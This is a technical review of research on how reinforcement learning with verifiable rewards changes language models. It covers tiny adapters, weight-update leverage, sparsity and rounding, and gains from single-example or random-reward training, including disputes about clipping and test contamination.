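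With so few parameters, training doesn't require a gradient. Kulkarni and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which tries one setting of the parameters at a time and uses all the results so far to choose the next. Each result was the number of problems the model solved out of 256. With 4 parameters, this method added 10.3 points to the Qwen base model's score on MATH-500, while GRPO added 6.9. A count between 0 and 256 carries at most about 8 bits, and a typical run had roughly 400 trials, so the search received at most about 3,200 bits of feedback. The advantage over GRPO had mostly disappeared by 8 parameters, and the search did worse than GRPO at 64 and 256.

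### Outside mathematics

Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides the closest test. It applied TinyLoRA to mathematics and also to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and translating questions into database queries. The small adapters kept 84–97% of the performance of standard LoRA.

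But these adapters received more feedback than a pass-or-fail verdict on each attempt. Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger adapter with RL, then used it as a teacher to give the small adapter feedback on every token. In mathematics, this produced training rewards 10% higher than applying RL directly to TinyLoRA. The results therefore show that a small update can hold the improvement in these other fields, but not whether one bit per attempt is enough to learn it.

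Their main purpose was to prove how well a trained model must perform on problems it has not seen. A small update has little room to memorise answers, so high accuracy on the training problems must mostly reflect something that also works on new ones. With probability 1 − δ, the drop in average accuracy from training problems to new problems of the same kind is at most

(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

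Here C is the size of the compressed update in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 problems, 95% confidence and a large n, the formula gives about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, it gives about 47, which is useless because accuracy cannot fall by more than 1. The 208-bit calculation assumes that the researchers chose the random matrices and the encoding method before training. If they did, the 13-parameter adapter cannot have achieved its GSM8K score by storing the training answers, though some of those answers may have been in the frozen model's pretraining data.

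A robotics experiment supports a narrower reading of tiny updates, that they change only how a model does something it can already do. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, took a 7-billion-weight model that could already move objects with a simulated robot arm and rewarded it for carrying them higher. Training 256 parameters with GRPO raised the carrying height by 85 mm on one training task and 44 mm on the other, and the robot still completed 93% of its attempts. Adding the word "high" to the instruction had almost no effect.

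Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that, in mathematics, the model already has the knowledge it needs and RL changes its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

The small file that gave the robot its new style also lowered its success rate on eight tasks outside the training set, from 96% to 54%. When Tcheng and Zhu scaled the update down to 60% of its strength, the success rate rose to 93% and about half of the extra height remained.

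### Bits relative to a frozen model

To use the 26 bytes in Morris and colleagues' adapter, a recipient also needs the fixed random matrices, the rule for sharing v, and the frozen Qwen model, from which to compute U, Σ and V. Similarly, ten bits can identify one of the thousand pieces a pianist knows, but they are useless to someone who hasn't learned those pieces.

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the necessary number of bits depends on the receiving model. They trained ordinary rank-16 LoRA adapters with SFT, not RL, then compressed them by different amounts and put them back into the frozen models. They calculated how much of the improvement survived as

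retained gain = (L₀ − L_c) / (L₀ − L_a)

where L₀ is the frozen model's loss on held-out examples, L_a is its loss with the original adapter and L_c is its loss with the compressed one. The "behavioural rate" is the smallest file that retains at least 90% of the gain, divided by the number of values in the original adapter.

The number of bits a dataset requires depends on the model. The same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model with extra mathematical training. For adapters of this size, with about 40 million values, that is roughly 2 and 5 megabytes. Labelling items in financial reports took the fewest bits of three tasks on six of the seven models, but on Qwen2.5-7B mathematics took fewer.

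These files are much larger than 26 bytes, but the two sizes measure different things. TinyLoRA limits the size of the update from the start of training, whereas David and colleagues compressed adapters that had been trained without this limit. Their test also requires the model to keep predicting the wording of example answers, while Morris and colleagues count only whether the final answer is correct. The rate also depends on the compression method, so a better one could produce smaller files.

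Another experiment shows how little of an SFT adapter may be useful. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with the correct final answers but with explanations taken from other questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the original 77.6%. Much of the recovery came from shrinking the update, which was too large but had a partly useful direction.

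File size still doesn't measure how much a model has learned, because a file can contain waste. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on prediction. In its setup, two people start with copies of the same model and the same questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the other person one answer at a time, using fewer bits for answers to which the model already gives a higher probability, and both copies train on each answer as it arrives. The excess description length is the total number of bits she sends minus the number needed to send as many new answers using the final model.

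Suppose sending 1,000 answers takes 400 bits, and encoding each new answer with the final model takes 0.3 bits. The excess is 400 − (1,000 × 0.3) = 100 bits, which is the information the model has learned from the data and can use on new examples. Random answers give an excess close to zero, because learning some of them does not help predict others. The excess also depends on the starting model, because one that already assigns high probability to the right answers has little left to learn.

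Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to separate training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one. Two models can do equally badly on a test before training, even if one already has the ability in latent form and needs far less information to show it. Their framework covers supervised learning, where there is a fixed list of answers to send, so it would need changes to measure TinyLoRA's RL results.

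## Released checkpoints: small changes in weights, larger changes in behaviour

The 13 trained numbers in Morris and colleagues' experiment worked because each one controlled many weights at once. Ordinary RL has no such restriction and can change every weight separately. When developers publish a model's weights from before and after RL, anyone can subtract one set from the other to measure how far training moved them. The distance is usually about a thousandth of the overall size of the weights. Supervised fine-tuning can move the weights more than a hundred times as far.

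One explanation for how such a short move can matter is that RL changes the weights in a direction to which the model's outputs are sensitive, so a small change in weights produces a large change in behaviour. The distance a model moves in weight space, where each weight is an axis and a model is a single point, does not determine how far it moves in function space, the space of possible behaviours. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same.

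### From weights to outputs

At each position in a text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Let Δ be the list of all the changes that training made to the weights. Applying a small fraction α of these changes shifts the score of token y by approximately αd_y. Its probability p_y becomes

p′_y = p_y e^(αd_y) / Z, where Z = Σₖ pₖ e^(αdₖ)

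The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is therefore αd_y − ln Z. KL divergence is the average of this quantity under the new probabilities:

KL = α × (average of d under p′) − ln Z

Let m be the average of d under the old probabilities and V its variance. For small α, the average under the new probabilities is about m + αV, because they favour the tokens whose scores rose. The other term, ln Z, is about αm + α²V/2. Subtracting one from the other removes m:

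KL ≈ (αm + α²V) − (αm + α²V/2) = α²V/2

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Doubling the step quadruples the KL. Raising every score equally has no effect, since V is then zero. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and training raises the score of one of them by 0.1. V is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so the KL is 0.00125 nats. If that token already had a probability of 99%, the same change would produce a KL of only 0.00005 nats.

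Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, applies this formula to published models. Averaged over all the positions in a test text, V becomes a sum over pairs of weights:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ, also written ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, and the sum is its quadratic form. The diagonal entries of F give the sensitivity of the outputs to each individual weight. The other entries show whether changes to two weights reinforce each other or cancel. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have 49 quintillion entries, but V can be calculated without writing them down. One computation gives the score changes at every position, from which V follows, and takes about as much compute as three ordinary passes through the model.

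### Leverage and total change

The length of Δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Dividing it by the length of the original list of weights gives the relative displacement, r. Shiromani divides the KL by r², then divides the result by the same quantity for random changes to the same starting model. This ratio is the leverage, ρ:

KL ≈ c × ρ × r²

Here c is the KL per unit of r² in a random direction. Leverage can be large because most directions barely affect the outputs. Suppose the outputs depended on only one of a thousand perpendicular directions. A random step would on average have a thousandth of its squared length along that direction, so a step of the same length taken entirely along it would produce 1,000 times as much KL.

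For a Qwen model with half a billion weights, c is about 98 nats per token. Shiromani trained this model on GSM8K with GRPO for 150 steps. At the lowest of three learning rates, its weights moved by r = 0.00034 with a leverage of 300, which gives 98 × 300 × 0.00034² = 0.0034 nats, or 0.005 bits, per token. A random change of the same size would have given about 0.00001 nats. If the model's own answers resembled the test text, a 200-token answer, the longest allowed in this run, would total about one bit, more than the 0.74 bits needed to raise a pass rate from 10% to 50%.

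The published models come from several developers. They include Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from many points in its training, along with "RL-Zero" versions made by applying RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The comparison also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair.

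| Training stage | Number of updates | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | 2 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL from the base model | 5 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| RL after DPO | 3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |

These figures come from a test on about 51,000 tokens of mixed web pages, chat, mathematics and code. Per unit of squared distance in weight space, RL changed the model's predictions on this text hundreds of times as much as a random change to the weights would have.

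The total change in behaviour depends on leverage multiplied by squared displacement, and it was much larger for SFT than for RL. One of Olmo 3's SFT stages moved the weights about 128 times as far as its RL run on mathematics, which gives a factor of about 16,000 when squared. RL's leverage was 125 times higher, so the total change from SFT was about 130 times larger. Across Olmo 3's two SFT stages and five RL-Zero runs, the total change from SFT was 106 to 243 times that from RL.

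The gap is narrower on text closer to the RL training problems. Shiromani also used a short file of ten worked mathematics problems, on which the mathematics run had a leverage of 4,356 and SFT's total change was only about 20 times larger than RL's.

These ratios are rough. Olmo 3's SFT and RL-Zero runs start from the same base model, so they have the same c, but the later DPO and RL stages start from different models, and comparing their products would mix different units. The formula also assumes a small step. Shiromani found that it held over the full length of the Olmo RL updates but only over the first 3–10% of the SFT ones. For two other models that training had moved by 12% and 16%, the true KL was 1.2 to 2.1 times the formula's value. The real gap between SFT and RL could therefore be wider than the products indicate, though Olmo 3's SFT may not deviate in the same way.

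Displacement also explains much of the difference in leverage. In Shiromani's own runs on the small Qwen model, SFT's leverage fell from 267 at a displacement of 0.00024, near the start, to 35 at 0.0013, while GRPO's stayed between 200 and 320. At about 0.0013, GRPO's leverage was only four to seven times SFT's, depending on the SFT learning rate. The released RL updates had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of SFT runs on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model at the same displacements. The training data differed in both comparisons, and the base models differed in the second, but the results suggest that a short SFT run can have high leverage too, and that SFT's leverage ends up low largely because training keeps moving the weights further.

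A model can still be learning when its pretraining leverage is about 1. Each update uses a small sample of text, which adds random noise. This noise is stronger in the directions that affect the outputs most, but training also corrects errors in those directions more strongly. In Shiromani's simplified model, the two effects cancel, and over tens of thousands of steps the noise spreads evenly in all directions. It then makes up most of the distance travelled and hides the useful movement. On mathematics and code, some stretches of pretraining had leverage well above 1, so not all of the movement was noise.

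### Forgetting and straight paths

RL's small total change may help explain why it damages a model's other abilities less. *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) predicts how much a model forgets from the total KL between the trained model and the original. If that is right, leverage alone is a poor predictor of forgetting, since a model can move a short way in a very sensitive direction and remain close to the original overall.

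Tcheng and Zhu's robot recovered most of its lost abilities when they scaled its update down to 60% of full strength. The quadratic formula may also explain this, since an update of that size has only 36% of the full update's KL.

RL may also move the weights along a fairly straight path. Shiromani cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that RLVR has nearly linear dynamics, meaning that later steps largely continue in the direction of earlier ones. A straight path would keep leverage constant as long as the quadratic formula holds, because leverage then depends on an update's direction and not its length. This is consistent with the flat leverage of the GRPO runs on Qwen and of 13 published checkpoints from the RL stage of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, where leverage stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600. Flat leverage doesn't prove that the path is straight, because a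 curved path could pass through equally sensitive directions.

If the path were straight, developers might be able to skip some training by extending an update beyond its endpoint. Shiromani tried this by multiplying updates by 1.5 and testing the resulting models on 150 GSM8K problems. One Olmo 3 SFT update had raised accuracy from 69% to 83%, but extending it lowered accuracy to 31%. Extending three RL-Zero updates changed accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction, which is within the noise for so few problems. Extension thus did much less harm to the RL updates, but it brought no clear gain. Across a wider set of models, Shiromani could not reliably predict which updates could be extended without harm.

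### The dispute over sparse updates

Another way to measure an RL update is to count the weights that changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after RL (in which they include DPO and similar methods). Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even after thousands of updates. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged.

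The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar proportion of entries changed in nearly every weight matrix. In the four models tested, the updates to individual matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its weights but gives an update of rank 4,096. The success of rank-1 adapters therefore shows that a low-rank update is enough for some tasks, but not that unrestricted RL produces one.

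Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparsity depended much more on the source of the training text than on the KL penalty or gradient clipping, which they could remove with almost no effect. Supervised training of a Qwen model on its own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that a model needs few weight changes to learn from text it was already likely to write.

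But the count depends on how the computer stores numbers. These models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 disappears when the computer rounds the weight. With a learning rate of one millionth, a common optimiser moves a weight by roughly one millionth per step, so the stored weight would change only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

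Some training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight, which accumulates these steps, and round only to run or save the model. Others update the 16-bit weights directly, so rounding erases a small step however often the optimiser repeats it. Shiromani compared the two methods in SFT and DPO runs on the small Qwen model. Direct 16-bit training left 36–99% of the weights unchanged, depending on the learning rate, and lowered leverage by a factor of up to seven. With a 32-bit copy, almost every weight changed. The GRPO runs also used a 32-bit copy and changed almost every weight, so their updates were diffuse.

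Rounding the weights when a model is saved can also make many of them look unchanged. Shiromani repeated the published DPO training of OLMo 2 with a 32-bit copy of the weights, then converted the result to 16 bits. About 48% of the weights matched the starting model exactly, the same proportion as in the published version. Rounding hid nearly half of the individual changes but changed the leverage by only 3%, so it had little effect on what the update did.

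Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already repeated the count with a stricter test in *The Path Not Taken*. The earlier count treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, so it missed real changes to very small weights. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. The lowest RL figures came from a small model that had trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. Most of the sparsity disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate. They also note that *RL's Razor* found little sparsity in models stored at 32 bits, although the extra precision did not improve performance.

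The effect of rounding is especially visible over a single step. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.6–1.2% of stored weights changed per step in six models at the start of RL on software-engineering tasks. It uses this to copy updated models between data centres faster, by sending only the values that changed. But many more weights can change over a whole run, so the per-step figure doesn't measure how sparse the final update is.

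The number of unchanged weights therefore mostly measures how small RL's changes are compared with the rounding threshold. The changes hidden by rounding could still contribute to the gain. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by repeating the training from the starting model while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With an RL method called PRIME, the resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for full training, so updating the other weights was unnecessary, at least in that run. The two models' weights also agreed completely at a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is weak evidence that they were the same. A change of one part in a thousand to a weight of 0.02 is only 0.00002, so that tolerance could hide much of an RL update.

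The changed weights may not be special either. A technique called DARE keeps a random share of an update's individual changes and enlarges them to compensate for the rest. If it keeps a tenth, it multiplies each one by ten. The average update remains the same, but the random selection adds noise. Shiromani derives the resulting damage, as a fraction of the KL that the original update produced:

damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p × ρₛ)

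Here p is the share of changes kept, and ρₛ compares the real update with one whose changes have the same sizes but random signs. For the OLMo 2 model's RL update, ρₛ is 474. The formula predicts 1.9% damage when DARE keeps a tenth of the changes (2.0% measured) and 21% when it keeps a hundredth (22% measured). Keeping a random hundredth of the changes therefore preserved most of the update's effect on the model's predictions. SFT updates have a ρₛ of about 3 to 6 in the models tested, and for them the formula is already inaccurate when DARE keeps a tenth of the changes.

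In the same measurement, ρₛ ranged from 354 to 1,226 for the five RL-Zero updates, so scrambling their signs removed almost all of their distinctive effect. The updates were influential because many small changes reinforced one another, not because the individual weights that RL changed were unusually sensitive.

### Which directions RL takes

*The Path Not Taken* argues that the pretrained model determines where RL's visible changes appear. It compares five models trained from the same starting point with different data and RL methods. For each pair of models, the overlap is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in either. In one layer, this overlap was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 for weights chosen at random. Mukherjee and colleagues had similarly found that two runs differing only in their random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights,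 compared with 37% expected by chance.

The proposed explanation has three parts. First, each RL update changes the model's outputs only slightly, because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces. Second, the structure of the pretrained weights steers this small change away from each matrix's "principal" directions, the ones a singular value decomposition ranks as strongest. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

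In several comparisons, RL left the principal directions nearly intact, while SFT rotated them noticeably. Any sufficiently small update would leave them nearly intact, whatever its direction, because the maximum rotation is proportional to the update's size. The visible changes also fell on principal weights less often than chance predicts, and on small weights more often. Rounding alone would produce much of this pattern, because it hides a given change more easily in a large weight than in a small one.

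The researchers then rotated or rearranged some of the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs. In the altered layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance, so the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged. But these operations also change which positions hold large and small weights, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern comes from a tendency of RL itself or from rounding.

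A more direct experiment froze some of the weights during RL. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst results of the versions tested. Training the non-principal weights together with the smallest weights closely followed full training, while updating only about 70% of the parameters. This supports the idea that RL works better when it changes weights other than the principal ones. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, also gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates.

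Yet Morris and colleagues improved mathematics scores with 13-parameter updates that acted only through the two strongest principal directions in each matrix. RL can evidently make useful changes in the principal directions, even if unrestricted training tends to make its changes elsewhere.

Findings also conflict on how sensitive a model's outputs are to RL's changes in weights. *The Path Not Taken* describes RL's route as "low-curvature", meaning that the outputs change little along it. It used the principal weights as a proxy, on the grounds that direct measurement was too expensive for long reasoning. Shiromani measured the effect on outputs directly, though on ordinary text, and found them hundreds of times more sensitive to RL's directions than to random ones, and also more sensitive to RL's directions than to SFT's. On that evidence, RL avoids large changes in behaviour because its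 steps are short, even though the outputs change quickly along its route.

High leverage also doesn't make a direction useful, because leverage measures only how much the predictions change, and they could change for the worse. DPO had the highest leverage, but it is designed to match preferences between answers, and its leverage depended heavily on technical choices. At the same displacement, two DPO recipes applied to the same OLMo 2 model differed in leverage by a factor of about five. How far the weights move is no better as a measure of learning. Shiromani cites a comparison by Hoy, Wang and Pan in which GRPO matched the accuracy of another method, evolution strategies, while moving the weights about a hundredth as far.

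Reasoning can therefore improve with little movement in the weights, because many small changes can work together and the outputs respond strongly to some combinations of them. This geometry cannot explain why one of those combinations makes a model better at mathematics. A network with random weights also has sensitive directions, but a short step along any of them would only turn one meaningless output into another. A short step can produce better reasoning only if the starting model already contains most of what the reasoning requires. Measuring how far the weights moved cannot show how the starting model acquired this, or how much the rewards had to contribute.

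## One training example and random rewards: gains with almost no task information

Researchers can test how much the rewards contribute by removing most of their information and measuring the remaining gain. Two experiments in 2025 did this with Qwen models. One trained a model on a single problem, and the other replaced the checker's verdicts with random rewards. Both raised scores on a standard mathematics test by more than 20 points. The results started a dispute about whether the models had learned anything and whether they had already seen the test questions.

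### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model with extra mathematical training. One of their problems concerns wind on a sail. The pressure is P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area, V is the wind speed and k is a constant. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first figures give k = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

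Each training step used 128 copies of the problem, with 8 attempts at each. At the best checkpoint, training on the sail problem raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on a single geometry problem instead gave 73.6% on MATH-500 and raised the average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems in the collection gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

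The answer key supplied only about 4 bits of information, because the model already gave the expected answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts before training. The run produced about 1.9 million verdicts, but, as with R1-Zero's multiple-choice questions, repeated attempts added no outside information beyond the answer itself. The text of the question adds perhaps 300 bits, assuming 3 bits per token.

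Choosing the problem also took information, about 10 bits to pick one from 1,209. Wang and colleagues first trained on the whole collection and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. But the choice didn't matter much. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 each added at least 28 points on MATH-500. The other two added 18 and 9 points even though they almost never produced a reward, because one had a wrong answer in the key and the other was too hard.

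Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the six-test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A group of eight attempts with one failure still produces non-zero advantages, so some reward signal remained. The training objective also included a small bonus for entropy, which encourages varied output whether or not it is correct. Without this bonus, the model improved little after step 150. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct steps with nonsense in several languages, but its answers to test questions were still readable.

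In further runs with the sail problem, Wang and colleagues changed the answer key or removed the reward:

| Training signal | Best MATH-500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.0 |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4 |
| Answer key: 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Answer key: 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Answer key: 4, which the model sometimes guesses | 57.0 |
| Answer key: a number the model never guesses | 64.4 |

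The entropy bonus alone added 27 points with no information about any answer. Training with the reward but without the bonus reached 71.8%, so the two gains overlap, and both methods probably correct some of the same faults. For example, the base model repeated the word "Highlight" on one test question and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some single problems, and from the full collection, to fixing the format of answers, but they found that the sail problem produced gains beyond this.

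The gains were much smaller outside the Qwen family. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score across six tests by 1.5 points, and training on the full collection raised it by 2.3. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 17.8 and 20.4 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several fields works even better.

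### Rewarding wrong answers and coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept a large set of training problems but changed the rule for rewarding answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps.

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
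| Incorrect | it matches the most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Of the four substitutes for the correct reward, only the random reward contains no task information. The format reward teaches the model how to present an answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect reward helps because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning. The incorrect reward also requires an answer that the checker can read.

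The substitute rewards were much less effective on other models. OLMo 2 and Llama models barely improved with incorrect and random rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 did make clear gains with correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results.

### Existing habits and answer formats

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using code in more of its answers. Before RL training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 and then predicted the output, since it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of these answers and 28% of the others. Most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. On average, questions on which the model switched from prose to code contributed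 58% of its total gain.

Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, also wrote a lot of code, but did better without it. Almost all of its gain came from switching to prose.

To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." With no training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. They also withheld rewards from answers that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Code therefore explains only part of the gain. Training also made the model repeat itself less.

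Changing the prompt can affect scores as much as training does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL, including the one-problem and random-reward studies, and found that most understated the starting model's score. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful extraction of answers gave the starting models much of the reported improvement without further training. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

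### How a coin toss can change a score

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that random rewards reveal nothing about which answers are correct. If R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, X is the question and H is the training history, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

The proof compares two training runs with the same random seeds but different answer keys. Neither run uses its key, so both produce the same attempts, rewards and final weights. The weights therefore cannot contain anything learned from the key.

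A reward set by a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, more than a reward for correctness had at R1-Zero's starting pass rate, but it carries no information about the answers.

Random rewards might seem to help because most of the rewarded answers are correct. But if most of a model's answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are correct and 8 of the 16 receive a reward. On average, 6 correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and 6 have −0.5, so the pushes cancel. In general, the advantage A is independent of the text and averages zero:

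average of A ∇ log π = (average of A) × (average of ∇ log π) = 0

GRPO does not follow this gradient exactly, because it limits how far a batch of attempts can change the model. It uses each batch for several updates and tracks r, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt. With a typical limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops having any effect once r rises above 1.2, and a negative one stops once r falls below 0.8. This is called clipping. If the advantage is +a or −a with equal probability, the average push on the token is

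- zero, if r is between 0.8 and 1.2
- a/2 downwards, if r is above 1.2
- a/2 upwards, if r is below 0.8

Clipping therefore pushes a token's probability back when it moves too far in either direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would be pushed down only if its probability rose above 1.02, which is impossible, but it is still pushed up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, so it has no such advantage. Over many batches, the model's most likely choices can become even more likely.

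Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Accuracy and the use of code did not rise as they had in the clipped run, even after 650 steps. But when they repeated the unclipped runs with other random seeds, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping and write that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

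Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two methods that follow the true gradient more closely, RLOO and REBEL. With random rewards, the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed flat under both. Under GRPO, it rose with one seed and fell with another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and the policy drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

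Random rewards can raise accuracy by chance even without clipping. Each reward moves the weights slightly, and these movements accumulate as a random walk. Even if the average update is zero, the average change in accuracy can be positive, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. A few runs with large gains can therefore outweigh many with losses.

Choosing which result to report can add information about the answers. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score can add up to 4 bits, even when the rewards contained none. Picking the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues did this in the one-problem experiment, but it cannot explain most of their 38-point gain, because the standard error on 500 questions is only about 2 points at 74% accuracy.

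### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues argue that the random-reward gains come mainly from contamination, meaning that test questions and their solutions had appeared in Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, after the Qwen model was released, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

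On this account, random rewards help the model retrieve answers it memorised from contaminated training data, because those answers already have a high probability and clipping raises it further. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain disappears when the base model is tested without the chat template (the standard formatting for conversations), which it handles badly.

For a test that Qwen could not have seen, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. The answers often had many decimal places, so the model almost never matched them exactly. The researchers therefore replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a graded reward:

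r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, the reward is about 0.80.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the format, faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

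This shows that random rewards do not work on every task, but it does not show that contamination is the reason, because the new problems were also a different kind of task, long decimal arithmetic instead of competition mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the model typically gave tokens in the ten-step problems a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has little effect. Random rewards could therefore have failed because the model had no strong habit to reinforce, even if their success on MATH-500 did not depend on leaked answers.

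Other evidence suggests that contamination is not the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers alone would not allow. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards can help even without contamination. They argue that clipping makes a model more confident, but that greater confidence alone does not improve it. They also argue that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training on them does it less harm.

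*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the contamination account by identifying layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it needs to prove. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

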